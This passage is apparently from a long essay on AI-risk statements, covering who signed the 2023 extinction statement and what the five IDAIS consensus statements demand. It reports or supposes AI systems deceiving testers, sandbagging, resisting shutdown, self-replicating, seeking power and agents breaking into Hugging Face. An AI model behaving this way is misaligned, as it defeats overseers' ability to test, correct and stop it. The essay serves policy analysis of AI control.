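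Defenders of the statements also reply that companies rarely advertise that a product may be lethal. Merchant would presumably say that AI companies in 2023 needed investors more than customers, and that investors are drawn to powerful technology. But talk of extinction also attracts regulators, and a chief executive who has signed such a statement has given useful evidence to anyone who later sues him for negligence. If the talk were reliably good for business, more AI companies might have joined in, but Meta's leaders did not sign. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said in June 2023 that it was "an absurd use of our time" to spend all of it debating a superintelligent takeover.

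Gomez and Meta also had commercial interests. Gomez ran a smaller company, and smaller companies have reason to dislike licences. Meta let outsiders download its LLaMA models, as The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted, and a developer can't recall a model that others have already copied. Anyone at Meta who admitted that AI might escape human control would have had to explain that policy. Commercial interest could therefore explain the positions of executives on both sides, so it is a poor guide to who was right.

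### Refusals and silences

The Center has not published a list of the people it asked to sign, so someone who did not sign may not have refused an invitation. But anybody could ask to sign through a form on its web page, and it added names after the launch, so public critics who stayed off the list had in effect declined. These critics include LeCun, Ng, Lazar, Howard, Narayanan, Gebru and Torres.

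Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, signed the pause letter in March 2023 and then testified to the US Senate in favour of regulating AI, but he did not sign the May statement. *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He was worried that "we're building AI systems that we don't have very good control over", which he thought posed many risks, though "maybe not literally existential".

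Elon Musk did not sign either, and his absence is harder to explain. He had signed the pause letter and had warned about AI for years. The Next Web's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) called him "a notable absentee", and the 2024 copy of the Center's list still lacks his name, though it includes Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of his company xAI. Reports of his absence gave no reason for it. He was reportedly backing a competitor to ChatGPT, but the heads of three competing companies signed the statement. Mark Zuckerberg is also best counted among those who gave no reason. LeCun's views were public, but they don't explain why his chief executive did not sign.

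Many people who did not sign are not known to have been asked, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and most of the world's AI researchers. Ng cited Chris Manning, a Stanford professor, for the claim that the field has "a large, quiet majority" who do not share the fear of extinction and believe that the risks can be mitigated. Manning may be right, but it would take a survey to find out, because a missing signature does not show what a researcher thinks if they never heard from the Center or never opened its email.

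The objectors disagreed much less about control than about extinction. Only LeCun's argument, if sound, would make controlling superintelligent AI a problem for later. Ng saw no way for AI to cause extinction and did not address control. Lazar and his colleagues disputed the priority given to extinction risk, while Gebru and Torres disputed the motives and framing. Marcus thought control was already poor in 2023 systems, yet he would have had more trouble signing the Center's sentence than someone who feared only terrorists' use of AI and fully trusted the systems themselves.

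### Meta's change of tone in 2026

On 22 November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay on X expressing a very different view from LeCun's. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems while people do less and less of the work. He found it "equally hard to imagine" people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

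Wang's reasoning began with a recent mathematical proof. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that Wang called AI research "much less intellectually demanding" than this proof. He therefore expected models to automate AI research, improve themselves, and then speed up work on biology and weapons until people could neither understand nor monitor it.

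The weak point is the step from mathematics to AI research. A computer can check a proof, but a new way of training a model has to be tested in experiments that take time and computing power. Wang named experimentation among the remaining gaps, along with specialist know-how and "plumbing". These gaps might slow the process he describes by years, but they would not make the eventual system easier to control.

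Meta's sceptics had not changed their minds. LeCun had left, and Wang had joined only in 2025, from Scale AI, the data-labelling company he co-founded. Wang's name is missing from the 2024 copy of the Center's list. Scepticism also persisted elsewhere. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to Wang's essay by writing that there was "no risk superintelligence is coming", and that the danger lay in the "technofascists" who control the technology.

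Wang called it "lazy" for the industry to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. He wanted the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'", but did not say whether Meta was on that path. In a second post he wrote that he was proud of Meta's record. The company had delayed its Muse model for months and signed the voluntary White House accord on superintelligence that September. Zuckerberg had also called on all AI companies, including Meta, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

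Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who had signed the 2023 statement, objected to his followers that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so, according to Common Dreams. Fithian wanted the companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China, which he said "would mean taking power out of industry leaders' hands".

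## What the five statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety say

The deal with China that Fithian called for would be easier to reach if scientists in both countries already agreed about the danger. Since October 2023, a small group of them has tried to put that shared view in writing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), five private meetings that each ended in a signed statement.

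Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first dialogue with the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, organised it. The Safe AI Forum, which started as a FAR.AI project, has hosted each later dialogue with partners such as the Beijing Academy of AI or an Oxford institute. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The scientists attend by invitation for about three days. They discuss the risks in private, write a consensus statement, and usually then present it to officials or policy experts who join for the last part. In Beijing, they agreed on their text on the first day and took it to senior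 Chinese officials and chief executives on the second, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

Participants may decline to sign. Tsinghua University (2023) reported that more than twenty experts attended the first dialogue and that only some of them signed. Those who do sign have had days to argue about the wording, so they are less likely to misread it than Bruce Schneier, who found in 2023 that he had misread a statement he had signed. But the statements are long, and both Chinese and Western scientists had to accept every claim and demand in them. This probably removes blunt language, which makes the blunt remarks that remain more interesting.

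Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards to discuss nuclear weapons. Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue, and his comparison is a little generous to the AI meetings. They have mostly discussed systems that nobody has built, while the Pugwash scientists were discussing weapons that already existed.

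### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first dialogue, which the organisers list as IDAIS-Oxford, ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the full statement in English and Chinese.

The signers wrote that people could easily get round the safety filters of the day, and that the most advanced systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also wrote that "there is a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", and that even aligned systems could destabilise or disempower existing institutions.

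The word "altogether" makes this a warning about complete loss of control. But it is a forecast, and it leaves open whether engineers know how to prevent the escape. Someone could accept it and still believe that careful companies already have the necessary methods and that a careless one would fail to use them.

The Chinese version is firmer than the English. In English, the signers believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese verb means "will". In English, developers "should" show regulators that their systems are safe, while in Chinese they "must" do so to win approval. These differences may only be a translator's choices, but what a signer agreed to depends slightly on which version they read.

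The signers wanted governments to require registration of any model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and models derived from it. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of developers. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how their systems would behave, and outside testers could compare those predictions with what the systems did.

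They also recommended "clear red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy, and governments should cooperate to build and preserve the capacity to do this. Registration would presumably help regulators find the copies. The remedy depends on the control that the signers feared losing, so it would work only if a system crossed a line while people could still switch it off.

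Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training as well as before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. The signed text would let a company start training before it had shown that its system was safe. In the press release, Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before they trained a system, and Russell said that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems."

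Finally, the signers asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. They gave no calculation for the fraction and seem to have meant "much more than now".

### Beijing, March 2024

The Ditchley signers had asked for red lines without drawing any. The second dialogue, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced five, which stand in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under them, no AI system should:

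- (autonomous replication or improvement) be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", whether by making exact copies or by creating new systems of similar or greater ability;
- (power seeking) "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence";
- (assisting weapon development) "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
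- (cyberattacks) be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm";
- (deception) be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" either its likelihood or its capability of crossing any of the four lines above.

The rule on copying forbids the ability to self-copy as well as the act, so a model that could send its own files to another computer and start running there without help would break the rule even if it had never done so. The rule requires both human approval and human assistance, so a developer could not comply by giving a system blanket permission to reproduce. People could still use AI to build better AI if they approved each new system and did some of the work. The rule does not specify how much of the work they must do. This omission matters because the human share shrinks gradually in recursive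 self-improvement.

The rule on power seeking applies only to what an AI system does. It would presumably forbid an agent with access to one database from making itself administrator of all the others, or from renting extra computing power that nobody asked for. But the owner of a share-trading agent wants it to acquire resources, and a chatbot gains influence simply by being popular. The rule's scope therefore depends on the word "unduly", which the signers did not define.

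A perfectly obedient system could cross the line on weapons by answering a terrorist's questions about nerve agents. The line concerns how much the system adds to the terrorist's abilities, so a chatbot that only repeated what is in any library would probably not cross it. The mention of the conventions is slightly odd, because those treaties bind states. The drafters probably meant that no system should do work that the treaties forbid.

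The word "autonomously" limits the rule on cyberattacks to systems that carry out the whole attack themselves. Such a system is covered even if a person ordered the attack, but a criminal who uses a chatbot to tidy up his code is not. The rule also applies only to attacks that cause serious losses, so companies can still use AI to find holes in their own software. Here too, the rule covers any system able to carry out such an attack, even if it never does.

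The deception rule protects the other four, because regulators can enforce those only if tests reveal what a system can do and is likely to do. A system that reliably faked its test results could break any of them undetected. The rule does not cover ordinary falsehoods, such as a chatbot inventing a court case. The word "consistently" makes the rule lenient, though, because a dangerous system might need to fool its testers only once.

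The World Economic Forum (2025), which mentions the Beijing statement as an earlier version of the same idea, distinguishes harmful uses of AI by people from harmful behaviour by the AI system. The Beijing rules on copying, power and deception are about behaviour and so about control. The weapons rule is mainly about use, and the cyberattack rule covers both.

To enforce the lines, the signers wanted every country to register models and training runs above set thresholds and to adopt matching rules. An international audit would check each country's rules, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets. That threat would put pressure on a small country, but it would probably work less well against the United States and China, which make the most advanced systems and are the hardest markets to do without.

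Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". These standards are very different, because companies can already run tests but nobody knows how to prove what a large language model will never do. Tests are also least reliable for detecting deception, since a system that could fool its testers would pass.

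The Beijing signers were still fairly optimistic, writing that keeping AI systems from crossing the lines "is possible" with a concerted effort. They thought research and good governance together "could mitigate most of the risks". They repeated the request that a third of research budgets go to safety, and promised to add to their list at later dialogues.

### Venice, September 2024

The third dialogue, held in Venice six months later, covered enforcement in more detail, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The signers expected AI to match and surpass human intelligence within decades, and noted that many experts thought this was imminent. They warned that loss of human control over such AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for everyone, and wrote that nobody had yet "developed the necessary science to control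 and safeguard the use of such advanced intelligence".

They called AI safety a "global public good", a term the Ditchley signers had already used. Economists use it for things that benefit everybody, whoever pays for them, so each country is tempted to let others pay. The signers therefore asked states to treat safety as an area of scientific cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Their three proposals appear in two slightly different wordings, one in the unofficial copy kept by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, and one printed by Gardels.

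Under the proposal for emergency preparedness, each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities would draw up a common plan for severe ones. An international body would then ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration of models and "tripwires", warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. Later it could enforce common standards by making market access depend on them. In the longer term the signers wanted an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". This goes well beyond testing and registration, and comes close to the prohibition that others would demand in 2025.

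The safety assurance framework is the most detailed of the three. Suppose a company finds that its new model is unusually good at breaking into computers. The framework would work roughly like this:

1. Scientists and regulators agree on red lines, starting with the Beijing list. For this model the relevant line is the one on autonomous cyberattacks.
2. They set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may cross a line or come close to it. One threshold might be the ability to complete half the stages of a simulated break-in.
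3. The developer tests the model. If it stays below every threshold, limited testing is enough.
4. If it passes a threshold, the developer must write a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the system is safe, as engineers do in other industries where failures kill people. For a very advanced system the case must also cover the company itself, including whether its staff have incentives to cut corners.
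5. Independent auditors check the developer's claims before release, with access to its staff, systems and records. If the model has passed a threshold, the state could also insist that independent experts approve the safety case before the company trains it further or releases it.
6. Monitoring continues after release. Regulators collect reports of incidents and of critical services that have come to rely on AI, and automatic checks test whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold. If the company had assumed that its model would have no internet connection, a check that found one would shut the model down.

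The signers also suggested that engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do, and that countries should recognise each other's versions of the framework.

The framework relies on safety cases because the signers think tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Copies of the text differ on what a safety case must contain. AGORA's copy requires "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe, while the copy Gardels printed has a looser requirement to show, in a transparent and explainable way, that the probability of harm is low. Quantifying the risk would be hard because engineers usually estimate such risks from a long record of failures in similar machines, and no such record exists for AI of more than human ability.

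If the science of controlling AI beyond human level is missing, nobody can currently write a convincing safety case for such AI, and a state that applied the framework strictly would therefore have to stop its development. The signers did not spell out this consequence, and they made the strictest step optional. States "should" require audits but only "could" require expert approval of the safety case.

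The safety case could also come too late. The signers mostly described it as a condition for release, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Only the optional approval before further training might have come early enough.

The last proposal was for research on ways for states to verify what developers and other states say about their AI. Outsiders would need to confirm, without learning a company's secrets, that it had run its tests and installed its safeguards. The signers hoped that countries could eventually verify each other's declarations of large training runs, using auditors, tamper-evident records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They pointed out that trusted verification had made international agreements possible before, despite political tension. Governments, companies and philanthropists would pay for the research through global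 funds. In Gardels's version, these should grow to a third of AI research and development, and in AGORA's to "a significant fraction" of it.

### Shanghai, July 2025

At the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the signers turned to deception and extended their claim about control to existing systems. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples and case studies. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, reports in its *Special Edition* (2025) that the signers also saw growing evidence that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Concordia thought that much of the text echoed the earlier statements, but that the remark about existing systems showed greater urgency.

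"Capability" means that a system can undermine its creators' efforts, and "propensity" means that it tends to. The difference matters because companies can accept a capability that a system never uses. Suppose a company plans to retrain any model that gives dangerous answers in tests, and one model has learned enough about this plan to give harmless answers whenever it seems to be in a test. The company releases the model and could still shut it down, but because of the deception it doesn't know that it should.

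The Beijing signers had said that no system should be able to deceive its designers consistently about the other red lines. The Shanghai claim is weaker because it leaves out consistency, and because a system can try to undermine a safety measure and fail. But the signers did judge that the behaviour they had ruled out sixteen months earlier was no longer hypothetical.

They said developers should have to carry out rigorous safety evaluations, including "red-teaming", in which people attack a system to expose its weaknesses, and should monitor their models before and after release. They asked states to agree on global red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also wanted both developers and states to support research on systems that are "safe by design", meaning that safety is part of the original plan.

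The Shanghai red lines prohibit actions, whereas three of the five Beijing lines prohibited abilities. A rule against actions is easier to accept because it lets companies build capable systems, but the harm itself may be the first proof that a system has broken the rule. Such a rule also works poorly against deception, because a deceptive system hides its actions. The demand for safety by design looks like an attempt to avoid this problem, since a system that cannot deceive does not need to be caught. However, nobody has yet shown how to build a very capable system that cannot deceive.

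The Ditchley signers had already written in 2023 that "sufficient human control" had to be ensured, so Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* was wrong to describe the Shanghai text as the first global call to keep AI under human control.

### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, turned to a different subject. Nearly all of its statement is about people using AI to attack others, first through cyberattacks and then through biological attacks. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the English statement and an official Chinese translation.

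The signers argued that AI was enabling more people to carry out serious attacks and making the worst attacks more damaging. They predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would have some hacking abilities previously limited to states. Some systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The signers wrote that "some damage is now likely" but that urgent work could still keep it from overwhelming whole societies.

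Governments should therefore strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and learn to test AI models for hacking ability themselves. Together with developers, they should set capability thresholds above which a model is tested before release and, where necessary, delayed. The signers wanted a legal compact for this because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. Developers should let trusted defenders use a new model first, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. They should also check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous capabilities. Delay matters most for models that anyone can download, because no one can recall them after release.

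The signers thought biological attacks were further off, but in two years AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. By mid-2025 the systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, though this is far short of making a weapon. The signers asked companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen orders, under mandatory rules that countries would coordinate. They wanted dangerous capabilities and data restricted to vetted users, and they asked developers of downloadable models to try to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They also asked governments to test how much models help experts and non-experts, so that such judgements "are not left to developers alone".

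The signers mentioned loss of control only in the closing paragraph. They wrote that what was happening in hacking should serve as a warning for biology and for the wider risks ahead, "including loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems". They compared a possible AI disaster to Chernobyl, which damaged the whole nuclear industry for decades. They wanted immediate action, with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake". The Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, so neither set of figures can be taken as an estimate.

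The shift to misuse doesn't mean that the signers had stopped worrying about control. Misuse was the nearer danger and is easier for rival governments to discuss, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants a criminal gang to shut down its hospitals. Some of the measures would also help with control, because a government that can test models for hacking ability will learn something about what those models could do on their own.

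But the statement defined the attackers too narrowly, as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that intend to misuse AI. Three months later OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and no criminal was involved. Checking users' identities would not have stopped them. The Beijing signers' rule against systems that can autonomously carry out serious cyberattacks, written two years earlier, is much closer to what happened, although the losses may not have been large enough to break it.

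### Which statement comes closest to calling control unsolved

The Venice signers came closest to calling control unsolved, because they said outright that the science was missing. The Ditchley signers implied the same when they wrote that adequate safety would take "immense research progress", but their direct remark about control was a prediction. The Beijing signers' belief that AI systems could be kept within the red lines suggests they were more hopeful, but it doesn't really conflict with the Venice statement, since a thing can be possible before anybody knows how to do it.

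Grammatically, though, the Venice sentence is about lacking the science to "control and safeguard" "the use" of advanced AI. This is plainer in the Chinese wording in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), where "use" is clearly the object of both verbs. Keeping advanced AI out of the hands of terrorists is part of controlling its use, so someone who thought that a careful company could manage a superintelligent system, but could not stop others from stealing it, could have signed honestly. The broader reading is still the natural one, because the preceding sentence puts loss of human control ahead of malicious use.

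The Shanghai signers' claim was stronger in one respect, because it was about existing systems and could be tested by experiment. But even if some of today's models undermine their makers' safety measures, it doesn't follow that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent one, since the measures might be poor and better ones might be on the way. A sceptic such as Yann LeCun could accept what the Venice signers said about the missing science, since he expects superintelligent AI to need methods that nobody has invented yet. He would object to their belief that such machines might arrive soon, which is what makes the missing science an emergency.

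## Who signs the dialogues' statements and what governments took from them

Neither Yann LeCun nor Andrew Ng is on any list of signers that IDAIS has published. Their absence is weaker evidence of their views than their absence from the 2023 extinction statement, which anyone could ask to join. People appear on an IDAIS list only if the organisers invited them, they took part, and they accepted the final text. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these did not happen.

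### The published lists

By the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 19 people signed at Ditchley, 24 in Beijing, 31 in Venice and 32 in Shanghai. Some of the best-known participants signed as follows:

| Participant | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua University | signed | signed | signed | signed |
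| Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua University | signed | signed | on one of two lists | signed |
| Gillian Hadfield, Johns Hopkins University | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | – | signed | signed | signed |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua University | – | signed | signed | signed |
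| Fu Ying, former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs | – | signed | signed | signed |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | signed | signed | signed | – |
| Max Tegmark, MIT and Future of Life Institute | signed | – | – | signed |
| Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory | – | – | – | attended |

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell as signers of the statement from the 2026 London meeting, along with "numerous other prominent AI researchers". If Zhang signed in Venice, these four have signed every IDAIS statement. One copy of the Venice list omits Zhang and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, but IDAIS's copy on FAR.AI's website includes both, so the omission is probably a clerical error.

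Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, did not sign the statement, although his laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue, two of his researchers signed, and IDAIS calls him a prominent attendee. IDAIS gives no reason. He may have objected to something in the text, thought that the head of a large state-backed laboratory shouldn't sign it, or attended only part of the meeting.

The number of names on these statements means little. Six of the 31 people on the Venice list worked for the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute, which had organised or hosted the meeting. One signer was a doctoral student, while Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Fu Ying came from politics and diplomacy. The same few scientists return each time, so the five statements are closer to one group's changing opinion than to five independent findings. The lists are interesting because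 the group includes senior people from both countries, who had to agree on the words.

### Company leaders

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta are on none of the four lists. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only employee of those companies on any of them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety signed in Shanghai and is also listed there as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI.

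Chinese companies sent more senior people. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai.

The head of a leading AI company has signed once, in March 2024, if Zhipu, now called Z.ai, counts as one. It does by the standard of Chan (2026), *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times opinion essay that groups it with DeepSeek and Moonshot as Chinese companies whose models are nearly as powerful as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. No one from DeepSeek or Moonshot is on the lists.

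Zhang Peng's signature is unusual because the Beijing statement's demand for a third of research budgets applied to his own company, Zhipu. But he did not promise that Zhipu would meet the demand, and the statement did not require him to report whether it had.

### What a Chinese signature carries

Most of the Chinese signers outside business work for state-run or state-supported institutions. Yao and Xue Lan are deans at Tsinghua, a state university, and Zeng Yi is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, signed in Beijing. Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, is probably the most official signer. He directs the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

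Wei Kai's signature shows that he did not expect the warning to get him into trouble, since a Chinese official who openly contradicted his government would be taking a larger risk than a Western academic. This is some evidence about Beijing's attitude, but it falls well short of endorsement. Bengio, Hinton and Russell also made their careers at public universities, and nobody takes their signatures for those of the Canadian or American government. Even if Chinese officials sign only what Beijing allows, their signatures can still tell us something about their own opinions.

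The signers' later careers are better evidence. In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, according to MIRI, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. All three had by then signed at least two statements warning that people might lose control of AI, which evidently didn't disqualify them and may have helped. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as the result of years of work by "policy entrepreneurs", beginning with a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. Its account of that work includes the appearance of prominent Chinese figures at the Bletchley Park summit and among the signers of the 2023 extinction statement.

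The signers also say similar things when speaking for themselves. In June 2025, a few weeks before the Shanghai dialogue on deception, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In April 2026, at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said there was no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk. He said that control is unsolved as directly as the Venice signers did, and without the ambiguity about "use". Xue Lan spoke at the same meeting, and his institute at Tsinghua publicised it under the headline *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

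### What Chinese officials have said about loss of control

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

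Such phrases are hard to interpret because, for a government that censors, "control" can also mean control over what AI says. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that AI should not be "getting out of control" and should be "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A chatbot that never discusses Tiananmen Square could meet that description. Xi's phrase about human control is harder to read as a reference to censorship, though he paired it with preventing "abuses and malicious use".

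The clearest official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, drafted by the standards body TC260 and released by Chinese authorities on 14 September 2026. It says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this trend "may exceed human anticipation and control". It lists disobedience and deception by a model as risks, and covers industry reports of models resisting shutdown, escaping containment, or "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. These concerns cannot be about censorship. But the framework treats loss of control as an open question, and its recommendations are not legally binding.

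### Echo and influence

Much of this resembles what the IDAIS signers had been saying, and the organisers believe that the dialogues contributed. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials who heard the red lines in Beijing in 2024 "expressed enthusiasm". *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, quotes a claim that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as references in making policy. An outside body, the UN's telecommunications agency ITU, makes a similar claim in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, which says that unofficial (Track 2) dialogues "informed" later official negotiations and cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements as examples.

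Neither ITU's word "informed" nor the organisers' account shows that the statements influenced governments. Officials may express enthusiasm to distinguished guests out of politeness, and a negotiator can be informed by a text without changing his position. Influence could be shown by an official document that cites a statement or borrows something distinctive from it, such as the one-third share for safety research, or by testimony from someone who drafted the document.

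The dates also make it hard to credit the dialogues with some government positions. Zhang Jun asked for a stop button three months before the first dialogue. China's rules on generative AI, which require companies to register public chatbots, took effect in August 2023, two months before the Ditchley signers asked governments for mandatory registration. Although the two texts are similar, China acted first, and mostly out of concern about what chatbots would tell people.

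Officials have also had other sources. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI. He is not on any of the four lists. The 2026 framework was partly a response to incidents that AI companies had publicly reported, so its drafters could have learned of them without meeting Bengio.

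Any influence the dialogues had on governments most likely came through signers such as Yao and Xue Lan, who can make the argument to officials directly. The dialogues may have sharpened that argument or given it international backing, but these signers already held senior positions and might have given much the same advice without IDAIS.

### Whether Beijing sees runaway AI as a distant danger

Kyle Chan argues in his New York Times essay that American safety experts too readily assume that China shares their fears. In his view, China's leaders and AI founders don't warn of extinction as Sam Altman did in 2015, and the danger is not central to Chinese policy. He attributes this to different expectations about recursive self-improvement, which American companies think may soon take off. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly,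 so they believe the takeoff is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree.

For now, Chan writes, those policymakers worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, psychological dependence, harm to children, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. They want resilient supply chains and wide adoption of AI, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up with American ones. The Chinese therefore had little reason to join in when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026. Guo's official response to the warnings from American industry was polite but cool. He said that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

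The official agenda at Shanghai supports Chan. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, from the same meeting as Xi's remarks on control, begins its recommendations with innovation, the spread of AI through industry and households, and open source. The preference for development isn't limited to China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the organisers of a 2026 UN meeting on AI collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

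MIRI's collection of Chinese quotations is a useful record of what people said, but poor evidence about priorities. MIRI gathered the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, and even many sincere warnings can't show how much time officials spend on other issues.

Chan overstates the silence of Chinese founders. Zhang Peng and Tang Jie had signed statements on catastrophic risk by the end of 2024. The Tsinghua scholar Xiao (2026), who argues for US-Chinese cooperation in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, sees a consensus on the importance of AI safety forming in China, as it has in the United States. She cites recent public remarks by Tang and by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, on safety evaluation and responsible deployment as companies approach human-level AI. But a founder can favour careful testing without thinking that his models might escape, so her evidence is mostly consistent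 with Chan's.

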